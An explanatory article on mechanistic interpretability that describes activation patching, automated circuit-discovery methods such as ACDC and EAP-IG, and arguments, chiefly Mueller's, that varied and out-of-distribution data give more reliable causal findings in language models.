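# Using varied and out-of-distribution data to find the causally relevant parts of neural networks

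## How do researchers decide which parts of a network cause a behaviour?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network turns its inputs into its outputs. Its researchers try to find which internal parts of a network produce a given behaviour, such as choosing "are" over "is" after a plural noun. They mostly do this by changing one part of the network while it runs, and they count that part as a cause if the output changes. They usually run these experiments on a narrow set of sentences, often one sentence pattern with different words in the slots. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) recommends looking for causes on more diverse data, then testing the findings on held-out data that differ from the first set in controlled ways.

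### The network as a graph

Most of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes something from the vectors it receives and adds the result to them, so each vector is a running total. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running total the residual stream.

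The model computes with two kinds of block, attention heads and MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons, which are small neural networks). An attention head moves information between positions in the text by reading from the stream at one token and adding to the stream at another. An MLP processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final position into logits, one number for each token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more likely it is to come next.

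Each block only adds to the stream, so its input is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier blocks. The network can therefore be drawn as a graph in which the nodes are the heads and MLP blocks, and an edge runs from each node to every later one. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model and the one researchers in this field usually study, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP block, for a total of 156 nodes. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) counts 32,491 edges. The number is that large because each head has three inputs, and an edge into each one counts separately. Two of these inputs, the query and the key, together set how much each earlier token contributes, and the third, the value, supplies the content to move.

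From here on, "component" means any part of the network that a researcher can change on its own, such as an attention head, an MLP block, a neuron or an edge.

### Patching one component

The standard experiment is activation patching. An activation is the value a component takes on a given input, and patching replaces it with the value the same component took on a different input. Mueller explains it with subject–verb agreement. After "The manager", the model should assign a higher probability to "is" than to "are". The second input, "The managers", differs as little as possible from the first but makes "are" the correct verb.

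1. Run the model on "The managers" and save the activation of the component of interest.
2. Run it on "The manager" and record a metric M, here the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are".
3. Run "The manager" again, but overwrite the component's activation with the saved one, and let everything downstream proceed as usual.
4. Record M again. The change in M is the component's indirect effect, so named because the input acts on the output by way of the component.

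With invented numbers, purely for illustration:

| Input | Change to the network | Logit of "is" | Logit of "are" | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The manager | none | 5.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| The managers | none | 1.5 | 4.0 | −2.5 |
| The manager | head A patched from "The managers" | 4.2 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| The manager | head B patched from "The managers" | 4.9 | 2.0 | 2.9 |

Head A has an indirect effect of −1.2, out of a total gap of 5.5 between the two inputs. Head B has an effect of −0.1, and most researchers would drop it. This choice is based on counterfactual dependence, which the philosopher David Lewis made precise in 1973. An effect depends on a cause in this sense if it would not have occurred without the cause. Effects in a network come in degrees, so researchers have to set a threshold for which parts to keep.

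The results of activation patching depend on the choice of metric. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference most because components add to logits roughly linearly. Probabilities are not linear in this way, so a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference can mislead when the run starts from the corrupted input. The model then favours the wrong answer, so a patch that only damages the model can still improve the logit difference.

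The choice of input pair matters even more, because patching reveals only components whose activations differ between the two inputs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from the same phrase in Italian locates where the model represents the prompt's language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" locates where it handles the landmark. In the manager example, a head that marks the noun as the subject of the sentence would have much the same activation in both runs, so it would score near zero even if the model could not do the task without it.

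### Three standard tasks

Subject–verb agreement is one of three tasks that recur in this literature. Indirect object identification (IOI) comes from Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, and Greater-Than from Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*. Each task consists of clean prompts, corrupted prompts that remove or reverse the right answer, and a metric. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov set them up like this:

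| Task | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt | Metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to | the second "John" becomes a third name, such as "Sally" | logit of "Mary" minus logit of "John" |
| Subject–verb agreement | The keys on the cabinet | The key on the cabinet | probability of verbs that agree with the clean subject minus probability of those that don't |
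| Greater-Than | The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17 | the start year becomes 1701 | probability of 42 to 99 minus probability of 00 to 41 |

Wang and colleagues generated their IOI sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small gave the correct name a higher logit than the repeated name 99.3% of the time, with a mean logit difference of 3.56. They traced most of this behaviour to 26 attention heads. Some detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and the "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

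Greater-Than is even narrower, with a single template and a pool of 120 nouns that can have a duration. On this task, GPT-2 small puts an average of 81.7 percentage points more probability on valid end years than on invalid ones. Agreement is the most varied of the three, because Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov took 2,000 sentences with different structures from an existing dataset.

### What to put in a component's place

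To switch a component off, a researcher has to replace its activation with another value. One option is zero ablation, which sets the activation to 0. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with this method. They point out that 0 is an arbitrary value and that later components may rely on the average activation as a constant offset.

Mean ablation replaces a component's activation with its average over a reference dataset. This erases whatever varies across the dataset and keeps whatever is constant, so the choice of dataset determines what the experiment removes. For instance, every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would still contain that information, which is a good part of the solution. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. They took a separate average for each template, because the same position may hold a verb in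 one template and a noun in another. Even then, the mean can be a value that the network never produces. Mueller repeats Neel Nanda's example of two neurons whose joint activations lie on a circle, so their mean falls in the empty middle.

Patching ablation avoids that by using a value the component actually took on another input. That input can be minimally different from the original, as in the managers example, or unrelated to it.

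The direction of patching can also change the result. In Heimersheim and Nanda's terms, noising puts a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the component is necessary to maintain the behaviour. Denoising puts a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether the component is sufficient to restore it. Suppose that component C is active only when A and B both are. Noising any one of the three breaks the behaviour, but denoising finds only C, because restoring A or B alone leaves the other corrupted. If C needs just one of A and B, denoising finds all three and noising finds only C.

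Real models contain something like the second arrangement. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads compensated. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) concludes from such cases that if patching a set of components shifts the output on average, that set is sufficient to influence the behaviour, but other sets may work equally well. Testing in both directions reduces this ambiguity but doesn't eliminate it.

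### From scores to a circuit

A circuit is a subgraph of the network that is meant to account for one behaviour. Wang and colleagues built theirs by hand, starting at the logits and working backwards through the heads. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) introduced an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) that automates the search. It tests edges by changing only what one component receives from another, leaving the rest of the sender's influence alone.

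ACDC starts with the full graph and goes through the nodes from output to input. At each node, it takes the incoming edges one at a time and replaces the edge's activation with the corrupted one. It then compares the predictions of the reduced graph with those of the full model using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is 0 when they match. If the replacement raises the average divergence by less than a threshold τ, ACDC removes the edge permanently. Otherwise it restores the edge. On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, and all 68 were in the circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found by hand. One weakness is that the result depends on τ and the choice of corrupted prompts, and in one case it also depended on the order in which the algorithm visited the edges. ACDC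 is also slow because it has to run the model again for every edge.

Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, get rid of most of that cost by estimating the effects instead of measuring them. Their method, edge attribution patching (EAP), multiplies how far an activation would move by the slope of the metric at its current value. For an edge from component u to component v:

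estimated effect = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · ∂M/∂v

Here zᵤ is the output of u on the clean input, z′ᵤ is its output on the corrupted input, and ∂M/∂v is the gradient of the metric with respect to the input of v, taken on the clean run. For vectors, the dot means a dot product. If a single-number activation falls from 2.0 to 0.5 and the gradient is 0.8, the estimate is −1.5 × 0.8 = −1.2. One backward pass computes all the gradients, so scoring every edge takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The researcher then sorts the edges by absolute score and keeps the top k.

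EAP only roughly estimates the effects of real patching. On a task about completing Python documentation, Syed and colleagues found a weak correlation between the estimated and measured effects (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were about twice too large. Yet averaged over three tasks, EAP was better than ACDC at recovering the circuits that humans had found, so ranking edges evidently requires less accuracy than measuring their effects.

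A flat slope does more damage. Suppose M barely changes while the activation is near 2.0 and then drops steeply on the way to 0.5. The slope at the clean value is 0, so EAP scores the edge at 0, however much it matters. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov fix this with integrated gradients, hence the name EAP-IG. They blend the two inputs in m steps, from nearly all corrupted to fully clean, and average the slope over the blends:

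estimated effect = (z′ᵤ − zᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ ∂M/∂v at the k-th blend

They use m = 5. With invented slopes of 1.6, 1.3, 0.9, 0.2 and 0, the average is 0.8 and the estimate is −1.2, whereas plain EAP gave 0. The repair made a large difference on the agreement task, where EAP's circuits were useless until they held 1,000 edges, partly because EAP undervalued the edge from the input to the first MLP block. It made little difference on IOI, where circuits from either method recovered about 60% of the model's performance, while circuits from real patching scores recovered more than 80%.

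Both scores are still in use. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) applies them to whole components instead of edges. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) note that a version of EAP-IG has the best average result on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, though they chose ACDC for their own experiments.

### Faithfulness

Once there is a circuit, the obvious check is to run it without the rest of the network. The researcher feeds the model clean prompts but gives every edge outside the circuit its corrupted activation. If the circuit really does the work, the metric should hardly move. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov put the result on a common scale:

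faithfulness = (m − b′) / (b − b′)

In this formula, m is the circuit's score on the metric, b is the full model's score on clean prompts, and b′ is its score on corrupted ones. A value of 1 means the circuit matches the full model, and 0 means it does no better than a fully corrupted run. In the manager example, b is 3.0 and b′ is −2.5, so a circuit that scores 2.2 has a faithfulness of 4.7/5.5, or about 0.85. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov aim for this level with 1–2% of the model's edges. The hand-made circuits reached similar figures, 87% for IOI and 89.5% for Greater-Than, although these come from somewhat different ablations and formulas.

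A circuit can score high on faithfulness and still miss parts that the model uses. Leaving out heads that push against the right answer can make a circuit look better than it should. Wang and colleagues tested for missing parts by removing the same heads from their circuit and from the full model. For some sets of heads, the two then differed by up to 87% of the original logit difference.

A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on which edges are counted as part of it. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of each selected component, including edges that the algorithm rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this raises a circuit's apparent accuracy by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits from EAP, EAP-IG, ACDC and a fourth method, with 30 random seeds per task. It found that the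 circuit with the better faithfulness score sometimes does worse on held-out prompts, even when both circuits are the same size and come from the same method.

### Sparse features and probes

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes how a single head or neuron often responds to several unrelated things, which makes heads and neurons awkward units to study. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are one attempt to find better units. An SAE is a second network trained to rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and researchers hope each feature stands for one recognisable thing. They can patch and ablate these features like any other component. Zero ablation makes sense for SAE features, since most of them are at 0 most of the time.

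A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as whether a sentence's subject is plural, from a model's activations. Probing does not intervene on the model. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but Hanna, Liu and Variengien warn that the model may not use it.

### Scores are averages

Every causal score described above is an average over a dataset that researchers chose. Syed and colleagues average the EAP score over pairs of clean and corrupted inputs, ACDC averages its divergence over the prompts, and the 87% for the IOI circuit is an average over sentences from 15 templates. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore argue that patching doesn't support claims about the model's behaviour outside the prompts in the experiment. They advise using narrow variations to explore and a wide range of prompts to confirm a circuit.

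An average also doesn't show how an effect varies across prompts. If one head lowers M by 1.2 on every prompt, and another lowers it by 2.4 on half the prompts and has no effect on the rest, both have an average effect of −1.2. Removing the prompts on which the second head has no effect would double its average to −2.4 and leave the first head's unchanged.

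## Why can a narrow dataset point to the wrong causes?

A causal score is an average over chosen prompts, so different prompts can produce a different list of causes. Mueller attributes part of the problem to the test researchers use, which counts a component as a cause if the output depends on it. This test can miss the early steps of a computation and causes that do the same job at the same time. He argues that diverse data would help recover these causes and filter out components that matter only for a few inputs.

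### What the test assumes

Under Lewis's definition, an event E depends on an event C if E would have happened had C happened, and would not have happened had C not happened. Activation patching tests the second condition.

According to Mueller, Lewis held that dependence is enough for causation but not required for it, because C also counts as a cause of E if a chain of dependences links them. In 2000, Lewis added that a cause can influence how or when an event happens, as well as whether it happens. This fits the graded effects in neural networks better. But circuit researchers turn those effects back into a yes or no when they apply a threshold, so Mueller thinks the problems with the yes-or-no version return.

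### The hiker and the boulder

Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls down a mountain towards a hiker, who notices it, ducks and survives. The hiker's survival depends on ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder. But the survival does not depend on the boulder, because the hiker would also have lived if it had never moved. Counterfactual dependence is therefore not transitive, since C can depend on B, and B on A, without C depending on A. In other cases C does depend on A, as when one billiard ball hits a second, which sinks a third.

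Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, found conditions that guarantee transitivity. In one set, A must be able to bring about every value of B, and every causal path from A to C must run through B. The boulder example fails the second condition because the boulder also threatens the hiker directly.

Mueller expects most chains in neural networks to fail both conditions. Many neurons feed into B, so A alone will rarely determine its value. Too many other paths also bypass B. If each layer has 1,000 neurons, there are 1,000 paths between two neurons separated by one layer, and a million between two separated by two layers. The exception is a bottleneck that carries all the information, such as the entire residual stream at the end of a layer, but a unit that large is hard to interpret.

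Anyone building a circuit therefore has to decide which components to keep. Keeping only those with a clear effect on the final output leaves out components that build the intermediate steps, but keeping every component that affects another makes the search slower and the graph too large to understand. Mueller recommends keeping some of these local dependencies and reading each edge as evidence only that one component affects another, not that either affects the output. He acknowledges that someone who only wants to edit or prune a model may not need them.

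### Counting in Pythia-70M

Mueller's one case study shows both sides of this choice. It starts from a circuit of SAE features that Samuel Marks and colleagues published in 2024 for Pythia-70M, a small open language model. The circuit explains how the model predicts "4" in a numbered list after items 1, 2 and 3. Marks and colleagues found two mechanisms in it, one that promotes the next item in an ordered list and one that copies list elements from earlier in the text. The first mechanism began at an attention feature in layer 3 with no incoming edges, so the circuit didn't explain how the model got from the text to that feature.

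Mueller ran the same search on the same data, but the target was the activation of the layer 3 feature instead of the model's next-token prediction. For each of nearly 600,000 candidate features, he estimated how much the target would fall if that candidate were set to 0, and kept those with an estimated drop above 0.4. He then labelled these by hand, using the text that activates them and the logits that change when they are off.

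The new circuit included the missing steps. Features in layer 0 respond to particular numbers, features in layer 1 to sequences of numbers in any order, and features in layer 2 to increasing sequences. In a parallel chain, the first features respond to all commas and later ones only to commas inside lists of numbers. Mueller concluded that the layer 3 feature responds mainly to numeric succession.

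The search also returned features that respond inside citations of the form "[@12]", which were common in the dataset. Mueller suspects that these features reflect how the model handles this dataset more than how it counts. He would rank the number-list features first because they do more to shorten a description of the behaviour. He did not repeat the search on numbered lists without citations, which would have tested his suspicion directly.

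The labels people give to components can also depend on the dataset. Sharkey and colleagues describe a 2021 study of the language model BERT in which annotators looked at the text that most strongly activated a given direction in the model's activation space. The annotators gave the same direction very different meanings depending on which dataset the text came from.

### Two rocks, one bottle

The other problem Mueller describes is overdetermination, in which an effect has several causes that are each sufficient alone. In another of Hall's examples, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the rocks shatter it. Either rock would have broken the bottle without the other, so by the counterfactual test, neither rock caused it to break.

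Mueller describes how this could happen in a question-answering model. Neuron A₁ detects geography terms, neuron A₂ detects political terms, and both feed a component B that predicts country names. B responds strongly to either neuron, but hardly more to both than to one. A simple version is:

B = min(1, A₁ + A₂)

Suppose that each neuron is either at 1 or silent at 0, and that ablation sets it to 0. The questions below are invented:

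| Prompt | A₁ | A₂ | B | B without A₁ | B without A₂ | B without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which country's parliament stands beside the Danube? | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Where does the Danube begin? | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Whose parliament is the Knesset? | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

On prompts like the first, ablating either neuron alone changes nothing, so both score 0 even though together they produce the whole effect. A thousand more prompts of this type would give the same result. On questions like the second, A₂ is inactive, so ablating A₁ shows its full effect of −1, and the same is true of A₂ on questions like the third.

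Pooling the prompts can hide the effect again. If 90% of the prompts activate both neurons and 10% activate only A₁, the average effect of ablating A₁ is −0.1, which may be too small to meet the threshold. The researcher would have to score the two groups separately to see the effect.

Whether both neurons are found also depends on the scoring method. EAP misses them because the slope is 0 when A₁ + A₂ is well past 1. EAP-IG finds them because it moves both at once. If both neurons are at 0 on the corrupted input and rise evenly, their sum over the five blends is 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. The slopes are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so each neuron gets an estimated effect of −0.4.

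Mueller also advises researchers to ablate active components and inject high activations into inactive ones. He would keep a component if ablation weakens the behaviour or injection produces it. In the example, a prompt that activates neither neuron gives B = 0, and setting either neuron to 1 raises B to 1. Injection therefore finds both neurons without a prompt that activates only one of them. But injection can create a state that the model never reaches by itself, so a successful injection shows that a component can cause the behaviour, but not that it normally does.

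Mueller objects to accepting a few missing causes in exchange for a fast search, because models may store some kinds of information more redundantly than others. If they do, the search would keep missing the same kinds.

### Backup heads

If Suzy's rock arrives first, it breaks the bottle and Billy's rock hits nothing, though Billy's would have broken it if Suzy had missed. Philosophers call this preemption, but they don't fully agree on how it differs from overdetermination. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) describes the exact meaning of both terms as elusive. For Mueller's purposes, the difference is that in preemption the first cause cancels the effect of the second.

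His main example is the backup name movers in the IOI circuit. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these heads mask the effect of removing the main name movers. GPT-2 small favoured the correct name by 2.57 logits. Removing the three main name movers lowered this margin by only 0.28, while the direct contribution of the eight backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

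Gong and colleagues also proved that a backup can be impossible to detect by ordinary scoring. In a simplified form, their example is:

output = q + (1 − q) · a

While the main heads work, a backup component has no effect on the output. The output's slope with respect to the backup's activation is 0, just as it would be for a component that does nothing. Scoring components one at a time in the intact model therefore can't distinguish the two. But once a researcher removes the main heads, the output depends entirely on the backup. Varied data could help only if it includes inputs on which the main heads are naturally inactive.

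Their alternative is to measure each head's ablation effect twice, once with the main heads present and once with them removed, and rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking puts a randomly chosen documented backup above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that uses only the intact model. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage lowered the figure to 40%, so the result depends on which heads are missing, not just on how badly the model is disrupted.

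Mueller considers preemption the easier problem because researchers can remove the causes they already know and look for new ones. With simultaneous causes, they have nothing to remove first, and they can't try every combination. GPT-2 small's 156 attention heads and MLP blocks form 12,090 pairs and about 9 × 10⁴⁶ subsets.

### Do language models contain simultaneous causes?

In 2024 Mueller conceded that nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He expected that when several components promote the same output, their effects will often add up, in which case ablating one component at a time can find each of them.

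The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) cites a 2019 finding that 70–90% of BERT's attention heads can be removed with little loss of performance. This is redundancy only in a broad sense, because a removable head may have a duplicate or may do nothing useful.

Causes whose effects add up can also look redundant if the metric is too coarse. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) tested models that process both images and text on cases where the image conflicts with what the model has learned. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing 21 heads together flipped the answer on some examples, and in 85.5% of those, removing any one head did not flip it. But removing individual heads did lower the margin between the answers by 0.2 to 1.7 points. An experiment that recorded only the final answer would have missed these partial effects.

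Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) built on Mueller's paper in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* and found the closest match to the two rocks. They looked for "OR gates", where several edges lead into one component and any one of them is enough to activate it. Noising tends to miss these edges and denoising finds them, so they ran both searches on GPT-2 small and labelled the edges that only denoising found as OR edges. They then removed one or two edges at a time leading into the same component. On the IOI task, removing one OR edge barely changed the output, as the theory predicts. The edges into an OR gate came almost entirely from heads with the same function.

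This is good evidence that GPT-2 small contains interchangeable paths, but it doesn't settle whether they cause the output at the same time. Chen and colleagues describe OR gates as typically linking backup paths, and some of those may become active only after another path fails. The labels also depend on how many edges each search keeps, so additive edges can be mislabeled if the noising and denoising circuits differ in size.

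In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026), Mueller returned to the question with Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, scoring each head in GPT-2 small by both denoising and noising. Denoising the name mover L9H9 (head 9 in layer 9) raised the logit difference by 2.575, but noising it lowered the difference by only 0.294. So most of the head's contribution overlaps with what the rest of the model supplies on a clean prompt.

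Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that knocking out the main name movers raised the effect of backup head L10H2 from 0.05 to 0.31 but left the effects of three other listed backup heads about the same. Even with these results, they write only that overdetermination and preemption "seem likely to be frequent".

Other researchers have found that different sets of components can each do the same task. *Causal Head Gating* (2025) reports several sufficient sub-circuits that share few heads, and *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion after testing every subset of selected groups of neurons in three model families. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that two circuits with little overlap can both preserve a model's accuracy, but the proof assumes that the model contains two sets of edges with matching contributions. Bayat Makou and colleagues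 cite a theoretical result that training on hierarchically structured data spreads a function over several components, which may explain this duplication.

A strict demonstration of simultaneous overdetermination would need two components that are both active on the same prompt. Removing either one must leave the output unchanged, removing both must change it, and neither can respond to the loss of the other. None of these studies reports a case that meets all the conditions. Interchangeable causes are therefore well documented in language models, while simultaneous overdetermination is likely but unproven.

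### Mueller's two recommendations

Mueller recommends that researchers "use more diverse datasets when discovering and interpreting counterfactual dependencies". He also recommends directly evaluating how well interpretability methods generalise out of distribution, on held-out datasets that differ "in controlled ways" from the data used for discovery. He adds that neither dataset should be confined to a single domain or rely heavily on templates.

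He expects diverse data to reveal causes that a narrow dataset hides, like A₁ above, and to remove components that explain only a few inputs, because their average effect will fall below the threshold. A single average can't reliably do both. If A₁ has a visible effect on only 10% of prompts, it gets the same low score as a citation feature that matters on 10% of prompts.

The paper does not test either recommendation experimentally. The Pythia-70M study changed the target metric but kept the data fixed. Mueller also suggests building toy models with known redundant causes to test search methods, and Chen and colleagues later did something similar with a one-layer transformer.

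Vaidyanathan and colleagues provide some indirect support for varying the data. When they corrupted the IOI prompts by using three unrelated names, all four induction heads, which help the model detect the repeated name, ranked among the top 26 heads, and one ranked second. When they instead only swapped tokens for similar ones, on the same model and task, all four fell out of the top 26.

### Three faults that varied data might expose

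A component can also pass the test and still mislead the researcher. This can happen for three reasons, and each needs a different check.

**Sampling noise** can make a component with no real effect look important. Suppose a head's effect averages 0 and varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 2 logits. Over 25 prompts, the standard error is 2/√25 = 0.4, so the measured average will be above 0.8 or below −0.8 about one time in 20. If all 156 nodes in GPT-2 small were like this head, around eight would still pass a threshold of 0.8 in either direction. With 2,500 prompts, the standard error is 0.04, and almost certainly none would pass.

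**An input-specific effect** occurs when a component affects the output, but only on some inputs, as the citation features may. It is a mistake to describe such a component as part of how the model does the task in general. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found circuits for different versions of the same task and tested each circuit on the other versions. Both circuits worked on both versions in only 43 of 136 pairs.

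A component can have a real effect on every prompt in a narrow dataset but respond to a different cue than the researcher thinks. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that recognise fish by the fingers of the people holding them. In subject–verb agreement, suppose every prompt resembles "The keys on the cabinets", where both nouns are plural, or "The key on the cabinet", where both are singular. A head that tracks the last noun would then look the same as one that tracks the subject.

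| Fault | More prompts of the same kind | More varied prompts | A controlled shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | exposes it | expose it only if there are enough prompts of each kind | can't separate it from a real failure to transfer without an unshifted comparison |
| Input-specific effect | confirm the effect without showing its limits | expose it if the researcher compares kinds of prompt | exposes it if the shift crosses the limit |
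| Unintended cue | confirm the effect and leave the wrong explanation in place | expose it only if some prompts separate the cue from the intended property | exposes it if the shift separates them |

A varied dataset may still contain an unintended cue. A researcher could collect subject-verb agreement sentences about cooking, law and football, and the subject and the last noun might still match in number in nearly all of them. Replacing "The keys on the cabinets" with "The keys on the cabinet" changes only the number of the last noun. The correct verb is still "are", but a head that tracks the last noun will now push the model towards "is". This test depends on the researcher already suspecting the last noun, and a head that relied on some other cue, such as the word "The" at the start of every sentence, would pass it.

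## How much does a circuit change when the examples are resampled?

Sampling noise is the easiest of these faults to test for. A researcher draws a second set of prompts from the same source, repeats the search and compares the two circuits. The usual measure of agreement is the Jaccard index, the number of edges the circuits share divided by the number found in either. It ranges from 0 for circuits with no edges in common to 1 for identical circuits. If two circuits have 20 edges each and share 16, they contain 24 distinct edges in total, so their index is 16/24, or 0.67.

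### Three ways to redraw the prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, ran this test on EAP-IG. They used GPT-2 small and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than and a simple form of subject–verb agreement in which every prompt was "The" and a noun. To build a circuit, they started with the 30 edges with the highest absolute scores and added more, up to 2,000, until a path led from input to output.

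They redrew the prompts with the bootstrap, a standard statistical method that draws prompts at random from the original dataset and puts each one back before the next draw. Some prompts therefore appear several times and others not at all. They also generated new datasets from the same source, and for IOI and Greater-Than they paraphrased the prompts.

The mean Jaccard index was 0.561 for the bootstrap, 0.790 for fresh datasets and 0.799 for paraphrases. If two circuits are the same size, an index of 0.56 means they share about 72% of their edges, and 0.79 means about 88%. The paraphrase average leaves out the agreement task. On the five combinations of model and task that all three averages include, the bootstrap mean drops to 0.43, while the means for fresh datasets and paraphrases are 0.75 and 0.80.

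Méloux and colleagues also measured circuit error, the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model make different predictions. They followed common practice and scored each circuit on the same data they used to find it, so these errors don't measure how well a circuit matches the full model on new prompts.

| Task | Model | Jaccard, bootstrap | Jaccard, fresh | Error, bootstrap | Error, fresh |
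|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Greater-Than | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.39 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.15 |
| IOI | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| Agreement | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
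| Agreement | GPT-2 small | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

### Why does the bootstrap look worst?

Méloux and colleagues read the low bootstrap figure as a sign that EAP-IG is highly sensitive to its data sample. Circuits found on fresh datasets of the same size should agree no better than the bootstrapped ones, because two fresh datasets would usually share fewer prompts than two resamples do. An average resample contains about 63% of the original prompts, and two resamples have about 40% of the originals in common.

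Something besides the resampling method seems to have affected the IOI errors. Llama-3.2-1B's circuits had an error of 0.66 under the bootstrap and 0.15 on fresh datasets, and repeating some prompts while dropping others is unlikely to quadruple the error. The original dataset, without resampling, already gave an error of 0.65 at the same settings. For IOI, Méloux and colleagues used both an existing dataset from Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov and the sentence generator from Wang and colleagues. The bootstrap probably drew on the dataset, and the fresh prompts probably came from the generator. If so, the comparison changes both the resampling method and the source of the prompts.

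For Greater-Than, the bootstrapped circuits agree less even though the errors are similar. A smaller original dataset would have this effect, because averages over fewer prompts are noisier.

Many of the Llama circuits also reproduced the model's behaviour poorly. On the agreement task, they disagreed with the full model on about three-quarters of the prompts. Their instability is therefore weak evidence about how stable a more accurate circuit would be. GPT-2 small on IOI is a better test, with an error of 0.11 and a bootstrap index of 0.67. The circuit found on the original data had 20 edges. At that size, circuits from a typical pair of resamples would share most of their edges, but each would have about four that the other lacked.

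GPT-2 small's Jaccard values also fell into separate clusters. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the search finds one of several distinct circuits, depending on the sample.

### How small differences change a circuit

A revised version of the paper traces the instability to variation in the effects from one input to the next. Even when the researchers measured the effects exactly, by real patching, the coefficient of variation was about 0.5 (a standard deviation about half the mean). For EAP's estimates, it was above 1.

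With a coefficient of variation of 0.5, an average over 100 prompts still has a standard error of 5% of its value. An edge with a very high score will stay in the circuit when the prompts are resampled. But the edge ranked 30th may score only 2% higher than the one ranked 31st, so they can easily swap places in the next sample. If the circuit keeps only the top 30 edges, that swap changes which of the two is included. Pruning can change the circuit further, because removing one edge may leave others with no route to the output.

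### Resampling compared with the choice of method

Changing the method can alter a circuit more than changing the prompts. Méloux and colleagues kept the data fixed for the instruction-tuned Llama, tried seven combinations of scoring method, averaging rule and ablation, and compared each circuit with the median circuit across the seven. On Greater-Than, the Jaccard index with the median circuit ranged from 0.086 to 1, yet six of the seven circuits had an error of 0.19 or 0.20. Changing only the averaging rule, from the sum of scores over prompts to their median, produced a circuit with an index of 0.086 and no change in error. On IOI, the index ranged from 0.071 to 1.

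Another experiment used random noise in the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer, instead of the usual patching. In GPT-2 small, more noise generally made the circuits less stable and less accurate. Above an amplitude of 0.5, the circuits became more stable again but performed badly, so a search can return the same bad circuit every time.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, compared prompt sampling with six other choices made in finding a circuit, including the metric, the ablation and the size threshold. He ran 15,840 combinations on the IOI task in GPT-2 small, of which 7,561 gave a usable circuit, and summarised each circuit in a short statement of its size and dominant layers. Two statements chosen at random differed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement placed the behaviour in early layers, and the next most common in late layers. Fixing the metric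 lowered the disagreement to 59.4%, but fixing the sample of prompts lowered it by only 0.09 percentage points.

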